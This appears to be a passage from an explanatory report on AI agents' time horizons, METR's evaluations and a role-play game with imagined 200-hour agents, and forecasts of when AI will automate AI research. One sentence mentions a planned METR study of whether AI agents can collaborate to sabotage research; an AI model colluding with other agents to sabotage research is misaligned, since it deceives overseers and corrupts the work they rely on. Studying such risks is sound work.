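Models did worse on the tasks METR added that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but its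 staff wouldn't yet use the results.

A likely reason for the gap is that developers train models heavily with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check each answer immediately. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

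If nobody wants to use an agent's evaluation designs, p is zero for that task and delegating it yields nothing, no matter how long the agent's horizon on coding is. A researcher might still take an idea from one of the designs and develop it, which would count as assistance. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects that trends on them will remain hard to establish.

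### Two imagined days with 200-hour agents

Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour game that METR's staff played to try to predict what research would be like with much better agents. A manager and two researchers played themselves, working on their current projects, but pretended to have agents with a 200-hour time horizon. Everyone else in the imagined world still had the models of February 2026, with horizons of about 12 hours.

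The players typed their own actions and their agents' instructions into a shared spreadsheet and completed two simulated working days. Kwa, as gamemaster, decided what the agents achieved. On clean, checkable tasks, the agents succeeded 50% of the time when the task was 200 hours long and 80% of the time when it was 40 hours long. Kwa used judgement to decide how they did on messier tasks.

Most participants thought they had done one to two weeks' work in the two days, or about 3 to 5 times as much as with February's models. Kwa gives this estimate little weight because optimism may have inflated it. At the lower end of that range, a horizon 17 times as long made people 3 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly as the horizon to the power 0.39. The horizon would then have to grow about sixfold to double people's output, which takes about nine months at METR's current rate.

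The yield formula gives a smaller gain. With overhead of 20 minutes plus 6 minutes per task hour, going from a 12-hour to a 200-hour horizon raises the best yield from 4.2 to 7.6, a factor of 1.8. To gain a factor of 3, people would also have to find quicker ways to instruct agents and check their work.

Agents carried out ideas as soon as players had them, so nobody spent days developing an idea first. Players instead spent their time understanding the results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and checking them when it was near the limit. One player was fully occupied on the second day just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Overnight, agents could do about 200 hours' worth of work, but only on well-suited tasks such as improving a clearly defined metric. Researchers would have to arrange their projects so that such a task was ready every evening.

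Tom Cunningham, who took part, compared the experience to running a research laboratory, where the head reviews other people's work and waits for the next round. He expected junior researchers to struggle to contribute. He also suggested having agents predict reviewers' comments and experimental results, so that people could fix foreseeable problems in a report before sending it out for a slow round of feedback.

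Kwa also sketched a future METR project on whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. The project would take 42 days, including about eight hours of work by the agents. The rest includes ten days waiting for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for a laboratory to review the findings. If the agents worked instantly, the project would finish less than 1% sooner. Researchers could run several such projects at once, at least until switching between them became too inefficient.

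The game can't show whether 200-hour agents would have good judgement, because Kwa had to decide how well they did on the tasks that required it. It is more useful for identifying what would slow people down if agents did everything else well.

### What autonomous scores are worth as people do less

Ines's output depends little on an agent's success rate while she does most of the work herself. In her week with two attempts at 16-hour tasks, delegation supplies 18% of her output, so a new agent that succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50% raises her output by 1.8%. With GPUs for seven attempts, the same improvement would raise it by about 5%. If she did nothing but delegate, her output would rise by 10%, in proportion to the agent's score. Where a person adds almost nothing, as in fast chess games by 2014, the team's score is practically the same as the autonomous score.

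This holds only for the kind of work the benchmark tests. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its own employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. A laboratory could delegate nearly all its optimisation work to agents and find that benchmark scores predict its progress there very well, but the same scores could still be a poor guide to how well agents choose research questions.

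Scores also become less informative as they approach 100%. Raising p from 90% to 100% increases the yield of delegation by a ninth, while halving s + v doubles it. Two agents with the same near-perfect score can differ by far more than a ninth in how long people need to explain a task to them or check the answer. At that point, evaluators would learn more from timing how long people take to set goals and check results than from another benchmark of task completion.

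### Forecasts of research automation

Forecasters have tried to predict when agents will do most or all AI research. These milestones go well beyond the crossover, which only requires delegation to be more productive than assistance.

Thomas Kwa built a deliberately simple model, set out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It dates from February and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model that inspired it. The efficiency of AI software, S, improves at the rate

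(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − d)

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power matter, and d sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of them doubles the labour available for the rest. As C and S grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%.

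Kwa assumed that efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. He also assumed that laboratories would double their staff and increase their computing power 2.6 times every year until 2029, and that both would grow more slowly after that. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. To push the date beyond 2036, Kwa had to assume both that capability gains automate few extra tasks and that improvements get harder very quickly.

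The parameters are educated guesses, and Kwa couldn't test the model against the past because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model also doesn't separate delegation from assistance. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January, which implies that AI made researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development the next month, according to the company's own index.

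Time spent checking agents' work could greatly reduce the speedup. At 99% automation, the model multiplies labour by 100. If people still spent six minutes checking each hour's worth of automated work, they would get only about nine times as much done. The multiplier would reach 100 only if agents did nearly all the checking too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects automation much sooner. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the calculation, using Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates, assumes that AI makes coding 2 times as fast today and that the milestone requires 20 times. The gain over coding without AI, which is the speed multiple minus 1, must therefore grow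 from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, the milestone arrives in 21 months, in May 2028.

METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and on 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved a later milestone forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The milestone, which they call a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

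Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much work Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

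In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd also extrapolates from Anthropic's record, projecting that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. He says that nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. Cotra warns that if faster research keeps producing better AI researchers, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Chess engines beat the best human players years before human help stopped improving the engines' play. A company whose AI researchers are superhuman by this definition might still get more from them by having people work with them.

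### Reasons to doubt the dates

The November forecasts share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, and both Todd's extrapolation and one of the methods in the table use Anthropic's data. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

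Anthropic's record also covers only a few months, so the date depends heavily on the curve used to extrapolate it. The share of work that Claude led rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, while an S-shaped curve reaches 50% in October 2026 and 99% the following June. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that Claude took over the easiest work first. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) also points out that Anthropic rated none of the work fully autonomous. Extrapolating the share that Claude leads under supervision doesn't show when it could do the work without supervision.

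The strongest evidence against a very early date comes from agents' performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

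The gap is partly due to measuring horizons at 80% success. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a slope of about 0.66, an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but they suggest that success on real work falls gradually with task length, and that agents fail at many short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to length. Naam considers the objection that some workplace tasks are impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with a slope of 1 its measured 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as if every task were possible.

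Even a 50% horizon of two hours is far short of 27 hours. OpenAI's October figures suggest that it is enough for delegation to overtake modest assistance on some tasks, but a company with such agents would still need its researchers.

The forecasters' record is mixed. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the coding milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, after weighing several methods, he had moved it to November 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the forecasters later raised to 75%. In November the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had put the chance of this much acceleration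 below 4%.

Cotra, by contrast, came to think her forecast was too slow. In January she predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original figure, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the result doesn't settle whether her original forecast was right.
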